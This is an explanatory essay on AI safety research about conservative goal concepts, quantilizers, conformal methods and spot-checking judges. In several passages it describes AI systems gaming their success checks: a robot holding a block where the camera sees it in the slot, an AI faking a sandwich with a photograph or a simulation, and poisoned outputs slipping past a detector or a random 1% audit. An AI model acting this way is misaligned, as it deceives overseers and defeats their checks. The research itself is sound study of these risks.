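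Taylor considers repeated sampling a bigger issue. Many burritos from f would together reveal most of f, and f could contain a dangerous message. If each of 100 independent burritos has 3 bits of unnaturalness, the whole sequence can have 300. The risk that at least one is poisonous grows only in proportion to their number, so the bound can still limit that risk, but it fails for a danger spread over the whole sequence. Taylor tentatively suggests limiting how unnatural the process that chooses f is. If that process has at most 3 bits relative to some natural way of choosing distributions, then the whole sequence, however long, has at most 3 bits relative to what the natural way would have produced.

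The bound's usefulness also depends on b. One commenter on the post argues that the vast majority of atomic arrangements closer to a particular training burrito than to any other would be toxic, so a learner that spread its probability evenly over them would make the bound worthless. Stuart Armstrong replied with a counterexample in which all the training burritos have the same level of radioactivity. The learned distribution then rules out otherwise normal burritos with a different level but still allows unnatural ones with metal in them.

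Even if b is correct, it is safe only for sampling. Taylor expects a search for the most probable burrito to produce a small, cold, crystalline one, because the atoms of a warm burrito can move in so many ways that each exact arrangement is extremely improbable. The Gaussian example has the same problem when each instance consists of many measurements. With 10,000 independent standard Gaussian measurements, nearly all normal instances lie between 98 and 102 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, and a detector that measures distance from the centre would give it the best possible score, but in practice no sample will contain anything like it.

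### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* is an optimiser designed to keep K low. An ordinary optimiser takes the best action it can find, but a quantilizer ranks the possible actions by how well they achieve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution, so K is 1/q. For example, if a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% raises that chance to at most one in ten thousand.

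Taylor introduced quantilizers in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. The announcement gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Ordinary traders very rarely cause crashes, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would seldom choose to cause one, even if crashes were highly profitable.

A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* notes that taking the best of N draws is simpler and has a similar effect. For the same cap, the quantilizer does slightly better. With K at 100, it picks an action at the 99.5th percentile of the goal on average, compared with about the 99.0th for the best of 100 draws.

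The same commenter thinks the important part of the work is a theorem that no method can do better if all one knows about the true cost is that the base distribution keeps its average low. The argument has two steps:

1. If a method makes some set of actions more than K times as probable as under the base distribution, then the true cost might fall entirely on those actions. The average cost would then rise by more than a factor of K. A method that must limit the rise to K for every possible cost therefore has to respect the cap everywhere.
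2. Under that cap, the highest average on the goal comes from making the best actions K times as probable and stopping when the probabilities add up to 1. That happens at the top 1/K of the base distribution, which is the quantilizer's rule.

This is the logic of the Neyman–Pearson rule again, with the cap as the budget.

The guarantee requires an assumption about what the goal leaves out. The post *when to use quantilization* describes a teacher who specifies a reward and demonstrates the task. The teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. In the original setting, whatever the reward leaves out can also only make an action worse. A commenter on Taylor's burrito post objects that the resulting bound covers losses but not missed benefits. If one action in a million under the base distribution would do immense good but the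 stated goal ranks it low, a quantilizer will never take it, and its results can be arbitrarily worse than those of a random choice.

### Conformal methods for designed instances

Taylor's bound uses only the largest density ratio. If the whole ratio is known, conformal methods can use it to restore their usual guarantee for instances that an optimiser chose. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this for protein design, where an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose better ones. They call the problem *feedback covariate shift*, meaning that the new protein depends on the training data, but the relationship between a protein and its brightness or effectiveness stays the same.

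The method gives a range of plausible values for the new protein's quality. It pairs the protein with each possible measurement, tests whether that pair is unusual compared with the training pairs, and keeps the measurements whose pairs are not. The true value lies in the range with probability at least 1−α.

As in the repair for a known shift, each training protein gets a weight based on a density ratio. But here the optimiser's designs depend on the training data, so the weight depends on how likely the optimiser would have been to propose that training protein if the new protein had been in the data instead. Calculating the weight requires knowing the distribution of the training proteins and the exact rule the optimiser uses to turn data into proposals. Engineers often know both because they chose them. The proof also requires that the optimiser propose only proteins that the training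 distribution could have produced, which rules out unrestricted search.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein that differ at 13 positions. The optimiser sampled variants with probability proportional to e^(λ · predicted brightness), so a higher λ favoured variants with high predicted brightness more strongly. With a target of 90%, the ranges for blue fluorescence contained the true value at most 92.4% of the time, so they were hardly wider than necessary. With little data and a high λ, however, many of them covered every brightness in the data set and were therefore uninformative.

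A larger experiment used over 8.5 million variants of a virus shell protein for gene therapy. The ranges again contained the true value about 90% of the time at every setting. At the highest λ, more than 17% of the designed proteins got an infinite range. To obtain designed proteins with known measurements, Fannjiang and colleagues filtered 990,000 existing variants so that those kept followed the optimiser's distribution. The filter kept several thousand at the lowest λ but fewer than ten at the highest. An ideal filter keeps one instance in K, so K would be in the hundreds at the lowest λ and above 100,000 at the highest.

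The guarantee survives such a search because the method can return a range that includes every possible value. Seeing how wide the range is helps an engineer decide how hard to optimise. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, which alone would have given no reason to stop, but above λ = 2 the designs became less likely to have a range entirely above the brightness of an existing protein.

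Designers usually work in several rounds, each depending on all the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution that has a density. The weight of each instance is the probability that it came last, given the observed instances without their order. Calculating this directly requires knowing the joint distribution and evaluating it for every possible order. With 20 calibration instances and one new one, there are more than 10¹⁹ orders.

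If only the optimiser's choices change, the unknown parts of the formula cancel. Prinster and colleagues then approximate the weights using only the last few rounds. Their ranges met the target coverage over five rounds of protein design with a simple model, ten rounds with a neural network, and 70 steps of a task in which a program chose its own training examples. Standard conformal ranges and a method that accounts for only one round of feedback fell below the target. Some ranges in the neural-network experiment were infinite, and the remedy was to limit how far the optimiser could shift the data.

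In robotics, a program's choices can also change how others behave. If a self-driving car leaves larger gaps, for example, other drivers may start to cut in, and the density ratio for that change is unknown. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) recalibrates each time the controller changes and assumes that small changes in how everyone moves have only limited effects on the calibrated threshold. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a margin to the old threshold based on how much the new controller can change the scores. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise corrects for controllers whose updated safety margins change future scores. All three rely on an assumption about how strongly the surroundings can react instead of a known density ratio.

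### Choosing the cap from data

The methods for protein design take the optimiser as given and report how uncertain its results are. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead ask how far an optimiser may go if the share of bad actions must stay below α. They start from a *safe policy*, an existing way of choosing actions that already keeps this share at or below α.

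A tempting approach is to estimate the rate for many candidate policies and deploy the most ambitious one that looks safe. This favours policies whose rates the data happen to understate. If 100 policies each have a true rate of 10% and somebody tests each on its own 50 actions, the best-looking one will almost always show 2% or less. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by making the choice part of the calibration:

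1. Collect actions from the safe policy and record which ones were bad.
2. For a given cap β, follow the optimised policy but cut the probability of any action to at most β times its probability under the safe policy. Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Estimate the capped policy's rate of bad actions by reweighting the recorded ones, and add an allowance in case the next action is bad.
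4. Raise β from a very low value, and stop at the last one before the estimate exceeds α.

The average rate of bad actions is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration instance were different. The user must be able to calculate each action's probability under both policies. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

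One experiment used artificial test problems that imitate the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences and was retrained on the results in each round. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose to more than 80% without a cap, but stayed near the chosen limit when one was applied. Limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better final designs than no limit, probably because the optimiser wasted fewer trials. The experiment checked feasibility directly, without a novelty detector, so the 80% figure doesn't show how many infeasible sequences a detector would have accepted.

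These methods can limit bad actions because the calibration data record which actions were bad. A user with unlabelled normal instances could calculate the same weights, but the weights would restore only the limit on false rejection.

The limit in *Conformal Policy Control* holds only on average, so an unlucky calibration set can still lead to a policy that exceeds it. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the chance of this below a chosen δ in every round. They estimate how far the data might understate the rate for any policy on a finite list, add that margin to every estimate, and deploy a policy only if its adjusted estimate is within the limit. If no policy qualifies, they use the safe policy.

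Guo and colleagues prove this only in the limit of many rounds, and their proof assumes that every action has some minimum probability under every policy. They tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, with a 4% limit on missed cancers, and on stock picking, with a 10% limit on choosing the worst investment. With δ at 10% in both tests, the method met its targets and had the lowest error rates of the methods compared. It also met its target in a third test, which limited wrong answers from a language model to 10%, with δ at 20%. The sequence of models in that test was fixed beforehand, so the answers did not influence which model came next.

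## Whether a goal concept learned from positive examples excludes strange instances

Capping an optimiser's search limits how far it can exploit a flawed detector. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed narrowing the AI's concept of the goal instead. For example, if its concept of a burrito is narrow enough, even a thorough search within that concept might find nothing strange.

### What the proposal asks for

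Yudkowsky describes the idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical topics. The learner should look for a simple rule that covers the positive examples and admits as little else as possible. In the article's first example, someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't, and at least four rules fit those labels.

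| Rule | Numbers it admits from 1 to 100 | Admits 7 | Admits 9 | Admits 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no |

An ordinary learner would choose the first rule, which is the simplest. Yudkowsky wants something like the second or third. The last is even more conservative, but it isn't simple and excludes anything new.

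The idea of a conservative concept responds to an early suggestion that people could teach an AI good outcomes by showing it smiling faces. An AI that learned the simplest rule might turn all available matter into microscopic smiley faces, because the same matter could make far more of them than whole smiling people. A conservative concept might admit only smiles on the faces of real people who feel pleasure. Yudkowsky would combine it with conservative planning, which produces things in the usual ways. In his example, an AI causes smiles with existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. He says this wouldn't solve the problem but would be closer to what people wanted than the smiley faces.

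Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. In this version of the proposal, the AI sees five burritos and five negative examples. The burrito it makes must not be an atom-by-atom copy of an earlier one, and it must not contain botulinum toxin. Yudkowsky hopes that the AI can learn what to exclude mostly from the positive examples. None of them happen to be poisonous, so a rule that stays close to them might exclude poisons that nobody thought to list.

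Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider an AI that is given detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must make a screwdriver. The simplest rule would include the tiny screwdrivers mentioned at the start. The smallest concept would include only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and because the AI can't reproduce any of those exactly, it might report that it is unable to make a screwdriver. A useful concept lies between the two. Taylor and colleagues say they don't know what counts as a reasonable one, or whether conservative concepts are a natural kind at all.

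Yudkowsky also warns that a powerful enough search may find a dangerous instance inside a simple, conservative concept. One of his suggestions is to treat an instance as suspicious if it is the only one in the concept with some property that the search targets. He acknowledges that this is difficult because everything the AI plans is special in having been planned by the AI.

### The case for exclusion, premise by premise

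With a calibrated detector in hand, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. All the training burritos are good.
2. The detector provably accepts at least 95% of further good burritos.
3. A poisoned burrito is unlike the training burritos.
4. Therefore the detector rejects poisoned burritos.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. A careful cook can make the first premise true. The second can be proved, as long as the further burritos come from the same source as the calibration set. The third is true in the ordinary sense of "unlike".

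The second premise implies only that the acceptance region is large enough to include good burritos, so the region might not exclude anything. The third premise is about differences that matter to the person eating the burrito, but the detector responds only to differences that change its score.

Suppose the score depends on weight, shape, temperature and the colour of the filling. Someone adds toxin to a good burrito, in an amount too small to change any of these. The score stays the same, so a detector that accepts 95% of clean burritos also accepts 95% of burritos poisoned this way, just as the bank's detector accepts a thief who buys the same groceries as the card's owner. The conformal proof also applies to the poisoned burritos, because their scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores.

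Acceptance is then no evidence that a candidate is safe. If 1% of candidates are poisoned in this way, 1% of accepted candidates are too.

The argument also needs the premise that whatever makes a burrito bad pushes its score above the threshold. No number of good burritos can establish this, because it is a claim about bad ones. The repairs people have suggested are different ways to make the premise true, or at least more likely.

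### Making the region narrower

Many bad burritos are somewhat odd in ways that the detector measures. A stricter threshold catches more of these, which is useful if discarding good burritos does little harm. It helps much less against poison that doesn't change the score, because the detector rejects burritos poisoned this way at the same rate as good ones, whatever the threshold.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen describes a related trade-off in an agent he designed with Marcus Hutter. The agent is reluctant to make unprecedented things happen, and a single number controls how pessimistic it is. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to outperform a human.

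A narrow concept can also exclude ordinary instances if it is narrow on an irrelevant feature. In the full version of the radioactive burrito example, in Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017), a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 in all food. Every training burrito dates from this period, so the learner treats the high level as part of what a burrito is. By the time the AI starts to cook, the level has fallen, and the learned concept excludes all ordinary burritos.

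If bits of foil sometimes got into the training burritos, the learned concept would tolerate some metal. The AI could then fill a burrito with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon, which raises the share of carbon-14. By the measure of unnaturalness from the work on capped search, allowing such burritos makes the AI's options look more natural. Taylor objected that a burrito full of nanomachines is surely very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but noted that such a burrito was still not ruled out, and thought he should perhaps have chosen a better example.

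The cook could easily discover half of this failure by testing the detector on a few fresh, ordinary burritos, all of which it would reject. This test wouldn't reveal that the detector accepts burritos with nanomachines.

### Simplicity

A short rule can exclude dangers that nobody listed. For example, "contains only ingredients found in the training burritos" excludes botulinum toxin, ricin and radioactive iodine, provided the AI can detect them. This is probably the best case for a conservative concept. The rule also excludes a harmless new spice, which seems an acceptable trade-off.

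But the rule assumes that a dangerous burrito can be identified from its list of ingredients. Red kidney beans can make people ill if they haven't been boiled long enough, and a burrito made with them has the same ingredients as a good one. A preference for simple rules is an assumption about the form of the concept, like the assumption that the healthy pump readings filled a rectangle. If the assumption is correct, it can supply the missing premise, but good burritos can't confirm it.

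One way to justify a narrow rule is to assume that the examples are random draws from the concept. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* considers this assumption for burritos, but it can also be illustrated with numbers. If a rule admits s numbers and each is equally likely, four particular draws have probability (1/s)⁴. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits 9 numbers, and "odd numbers up to 100" admits 50. The four examples are therefore (50/9)⁴, or about 950, times as probable under the narrower rule, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. They are only 2.7 times as probable under "primes from 3 to 19" as under "odd numbers from 3 to 19", so a modest preference for simplicity could favor the odd-number rule instead.

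In Yudkowsky's example, however, the learner chooses which numbers to ask about. The examples include no large numbers because nobody asked about any, so the factor of 950 disappears. Taylor calls the sampling assumption overly strong for burritos. She adds that with uniform draws, the assumption would favour burritos of low complexity, because there are so few that including them barely enlarges the set the rule covers.

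Alex Turner turned the balance between simplicity and narrowness into a training objective in *Open-Category Classification*. The classifier can answer "cat", "dog" or "unknown", for example, and it pays three penalties:

- one for mistakes on the training data;
- one for the complexity of its rule;
- one for the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to anything other than "unknown".

A few unusual cats may fall outside the boundary at first, because including them would increase the volume penalty too much. As more such cats appear in the training data, the penalty for mistakes grows until the boundary expands to include them. A commenter considered multiplying the two penalties, but noticed that the classifier could then get a perfect score by calling everything unknown.

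For a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests, one can calculate the volume by counting the inputs that reach each answer. A neural network that classifies photographs has far too many possible inputs to count, so Turner suggests compressing each image into a much shorter list of numbers and measuring volume in that compressed space. This has the same problem as the two engineers' units, since a different compression gives a different volume. Turner also notes that the compressed space must have room for unknown inputs away from the known ones. If the compression drops the toxin, a poisoned burrito and a clean one land on the same point, and no boundary can separate them. Turner presents the idea as something to test and reports no experiment.

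### More negative examples

Another option is to show the AI some poisoned burritos. Yudkowsky doesn't want to depend on this because an AI that has seen burritos with botulinum toxin may not learn to avoid ricin, and one that has seen both may still use radioactive iodine.

A commenter on his article suggested that a conservative concept might just be a simple classifier that penalizes false acceptance much more than false rejection, say a hundred times as heavily. The reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false acceptances, and that the difficulty is training data that are ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. The heavier penalty also applies only to mistakes that can be measured on the training data. If the negative examples include no poisoned burrito, the measured error for accepting one is zero, however heavily false acceptance is weighted.

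Negative examples can bound a detector's false-acceptance rate, but only for objects of the same kind. If a detector correctly rejects 10,000 non-screwdrivers that weren't used in its training, its false-acceptance rate for such objects is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If those objects were hammers, spoons and chairs, the bound doesn't cover the tiny screwdriver.

Taylor and colleagues make the same complaint about training on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs constructed to fool a classifier. After training on many of them with correct labels, the networks of the time could still be fooled by others. People may also struggle to decide on the correct label for a very weird object.

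### Judging causes instead of appearances

The learned concept included the poisoned burrito because the toxin didn't affect the measurements. Yudkowsky proposes drawing the concept's boundary around the causes of what the AI observes. He points out that two burritos can produce the same image even when only one is poisonous.

A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a real example of this mistake, which they heard about from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group showed a robot how to do a task, which the commenter thinks was putting a block into a slot, and trained it to recognise success. The robot then held the block some distance from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. The commenter believes the group fixed this by adding the robot's joint positions to the data.

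Adding sensors makes such tricks harder, but Taylor and colleagues don't expect this to keep working as AI systems become more capable. In their example, an AI whose task is to put a sandwich in a room could instead place a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. They suggest that the AI describe each situation by features that help predict future observations. The photograph and the sandwich look alike now, but they would look different if the camera moved, so their features should differ.

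An AI could defeat this by connecting itself to a simulation in which every future observation fits a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues have a tentative answer, which is to allow only features that change slowly:

1. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it can still check the room and find no sandwich. The features at that moment are therefore far from those of a room with a sandwich.
2. Slow features can't jump, so they are still far away just after the AI has entered.
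3. The AI therefore doesn't count the simulation as success.

They regard this as worth exploring and say that it needs both theory and experiments.

Unlike the others, this repair deals directly with poison that leaves the score unchanged, but a person or training process has to pick the right causes. Suppose a user holds up strawberries to a webcam while a colleague presses a button for each one. Arbital points out that "strawberries" and "things that make the colleague press the button" both fit the data. An AI with the second goal might find a way to get the button pressed without any strawberries.

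Measuring more things can also make a strange burrito harder to detect. Suppose a burrito has several independent measurements, each standard Gaussian for good burritos, and a strange burrito differs only in that one measurement has mean 4. The detector rejects a burrito if any measurement falls outside its range, and the ranges are wide enough that it rejects 5% of good burritos overall.

| Number of measurements | Accepted range for each | Strange burritos accepted |
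|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 2% |
| 10 | −2.80 to 2.80 | 11% |
| 100 | −3.47 to 3.47 | 28% |
| 1,000 | −4.05 to 4.05 | 49% |

The measurements share the same allowance of false rejections, so adding more requires a looser threshold for each. The extra measurements may still be worthwhile, because a detector that measures only one thing will miss every burrito that is strange only in another respect.

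### Asking a person

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could show its unusual plans and products to the user before going ahead. After a false rejection, the user would then have to answer a question but could still get the burrito.

But the user sees only the burritos that the detector rejects. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and 10 contain the toxin that leaves the score unchanged. With a 5% limit, the detector sends the user about 50 good burritos and an average of 0.5 poisoned ones. Even if the user never makes a mistake, the detector accepts nine or ten poisoned burritos that the user never checks. The user would catch as many on average by checking 50 burritos at random.

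*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of systems that face unfamiliar inputs, similarly points out that learners can reject the inputs they are uncertain about and still accept unknown ones. A learner isn't always uncertain about an unknown input.

It might be better for the learner to ask for guidance when the rules that fit its data disagree. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with the story of a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network learned to judge brightness. A learner that kept both rules, tank type and brightness, would ask about a bright picture of an American tank because the rules would classify it differently.

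This approach is called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. Under suitable conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. Taylor and colleagues prefer this kind of guarantee to conformal prediction's 95%, which they consider insufficient for their purposes because a single error could be very harmful. They also suggest that a conservative concept could consist of just the unambiguously positive instances. With positive examples alone, these are the instances included in every candidate concept that fits the examples, as in the closure algorithm.

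The guarantee holds only if one of the learner's candidate rules is right, and efficient methods exist only for simple families of rules. In the kitchen example, the AI will ask about the poisoned burrito only if it can detect the toxin and at least one candidate rule mentions it. If no rule mentions the toxin, they all classify the burrito as fine.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discussed the proposal with Yudkowsky on Arbital in March 2016. Christiano (2016) first suggested an alternative in which the AI considers many possible meanings of "burrito", gives each a probability, and makes the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing possible.

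Yudkowsky wasn't sure that learning a goal concept from examples would exclude strange instances. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, an AI might aim for a burrito far fresher than any normal one.

Whether a learned goal concept excludes strange instances depends on which meanings the AI considers. Suppose it gives a 60% probability that "burrito" means "fresher than the stale ones" and 40% that it means "about as fresh as the good ones". An ordinary fresh burrito qualifies under both meanings, so its probability of being a burrito is 100%, while an absurdly fresh one gets only 60%. Christiano's method picks the ordinary one. If the AI never considers the second meaning, both get 100%, and the method has no reason to avoid the absurd one. Yudkowsky accepted that Christiano's method might be equivalent to building in conservatism directly if the AI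 were imaginative enough, but he thought the direct approach could be easier for systems that aren't far beyond human ability. He also worried about an object so strange that its appearance would somehow make people certain it was a burrito.

Three days later, Christiano raised a more basic objection. He wrote that he felt "hopeless" about relying on the AI to extend the concept from the examples to new cases as people intended. He contrasted this with defining a burrito as whatever some real checking process would identify as a burrito given enough time, so that the AI only has to avoid mistakes about the verdict. He argued that conservative concepts need no special work in that second case. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI rewarded for passing the check will learn it anyway, because making definite burritos is a good way to earn rewards.

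This puzzled Yudkowsky because extending a concept cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much easier than defining an ideal judge of burritos, who would have to know about every poison that people could ever discover. He asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that the AI couldn't tamper with or fool with a poison unknown to its builders.

Christiano replied that it depends on how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but he thought it more likely that the judge need only be somewhat more capable than the AI that makes the burritos. If the judge checked perhaps 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computing power on each check as the AI used to make the burrito, and the checks would increase the total computing power used by only half. He didn't think simply asking the judge for a verdict would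 work, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge win probably the biggest open problem for his approach.

For the first situation, the mathematics is closer to Christiano's view. Cautious extension may well be easier to attempt than building an ideal judge, but there is no proof that it excludes the poisoned burrito. Christiano's approach avoids this problem by supplying labels for whatever the AI actually makes, including new kinds of bad burrito. It requires that the judge can recognise them and that the first few are survivable. If the judge checks a random 1% of burritos, an AI that starts making poisoned ones will make 99 of them on average before the judge sees one.

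A similar disagreement appears in the comments on Arbital's list of open subproblems. One commenter wants to treat nearly all of these safety problems as learning problems and says that which of them will be hard is an empirical question. The other fears that the answer will come too late. A small system might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because its test problems were of the same kind as its training problems. A detector trained on good burritos would have this problem if it were tested only on more good burritos.

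### What the false-rejection limit is still good for

The false-rejection limit addresses one worry about conservative concepts, which is that they might be too narrow to be useful. A concept that contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers rejects every new one, so it fails any such limit. A detector that meets a 5% limit accepts at least 95% of new screwdrivers from the same factory.

The AI's own screwdrivers don't come from that factory, and Taylor and colleagues mention that the AI may not have the exact shades of paint used in the training examples. A detector sensitive enough to notice the difference could reject all of its screwdrivers, however good they were. To find out whether the AI can use the concept, somebody has to inspect a sample of the screwdrivers it makes and calibrate the detector on the good ones.

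The user can also use the limit to estimate how many questions to expect. If the AI proposes 200 good burritos a month and the detector has a 5% limit, the user will answer about ten questions or fewer on average. A user with time for only two questions can choose a 1% limit instead.

Conservative planning needs more care because a plan has many steps. With a 5% limit on each step, a good plan of 50 steps can prompt two or three questions on average. Lowering the limit to 0.2% per step ensures that at most 10% of good plans prompt any question, since 50 × 0.2% is 10%, but this takes at least 499 calibration steps. Giving each plan the score of its strangest step and calibrating on whole plans requires less data. A 10% limit is then possible with nine plans, although more plans would make the true rate more predictable.

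A sudden rise in the number of questions is a useful warning. If it goes from ten a month to forty, either the ingredients have changed or the AI has started doing something odd, and the user should find out which. But a steady ten a month doesn't show that the burritos are safe, because the AI could be making any number of poisoned ones whose scores look ordinary.
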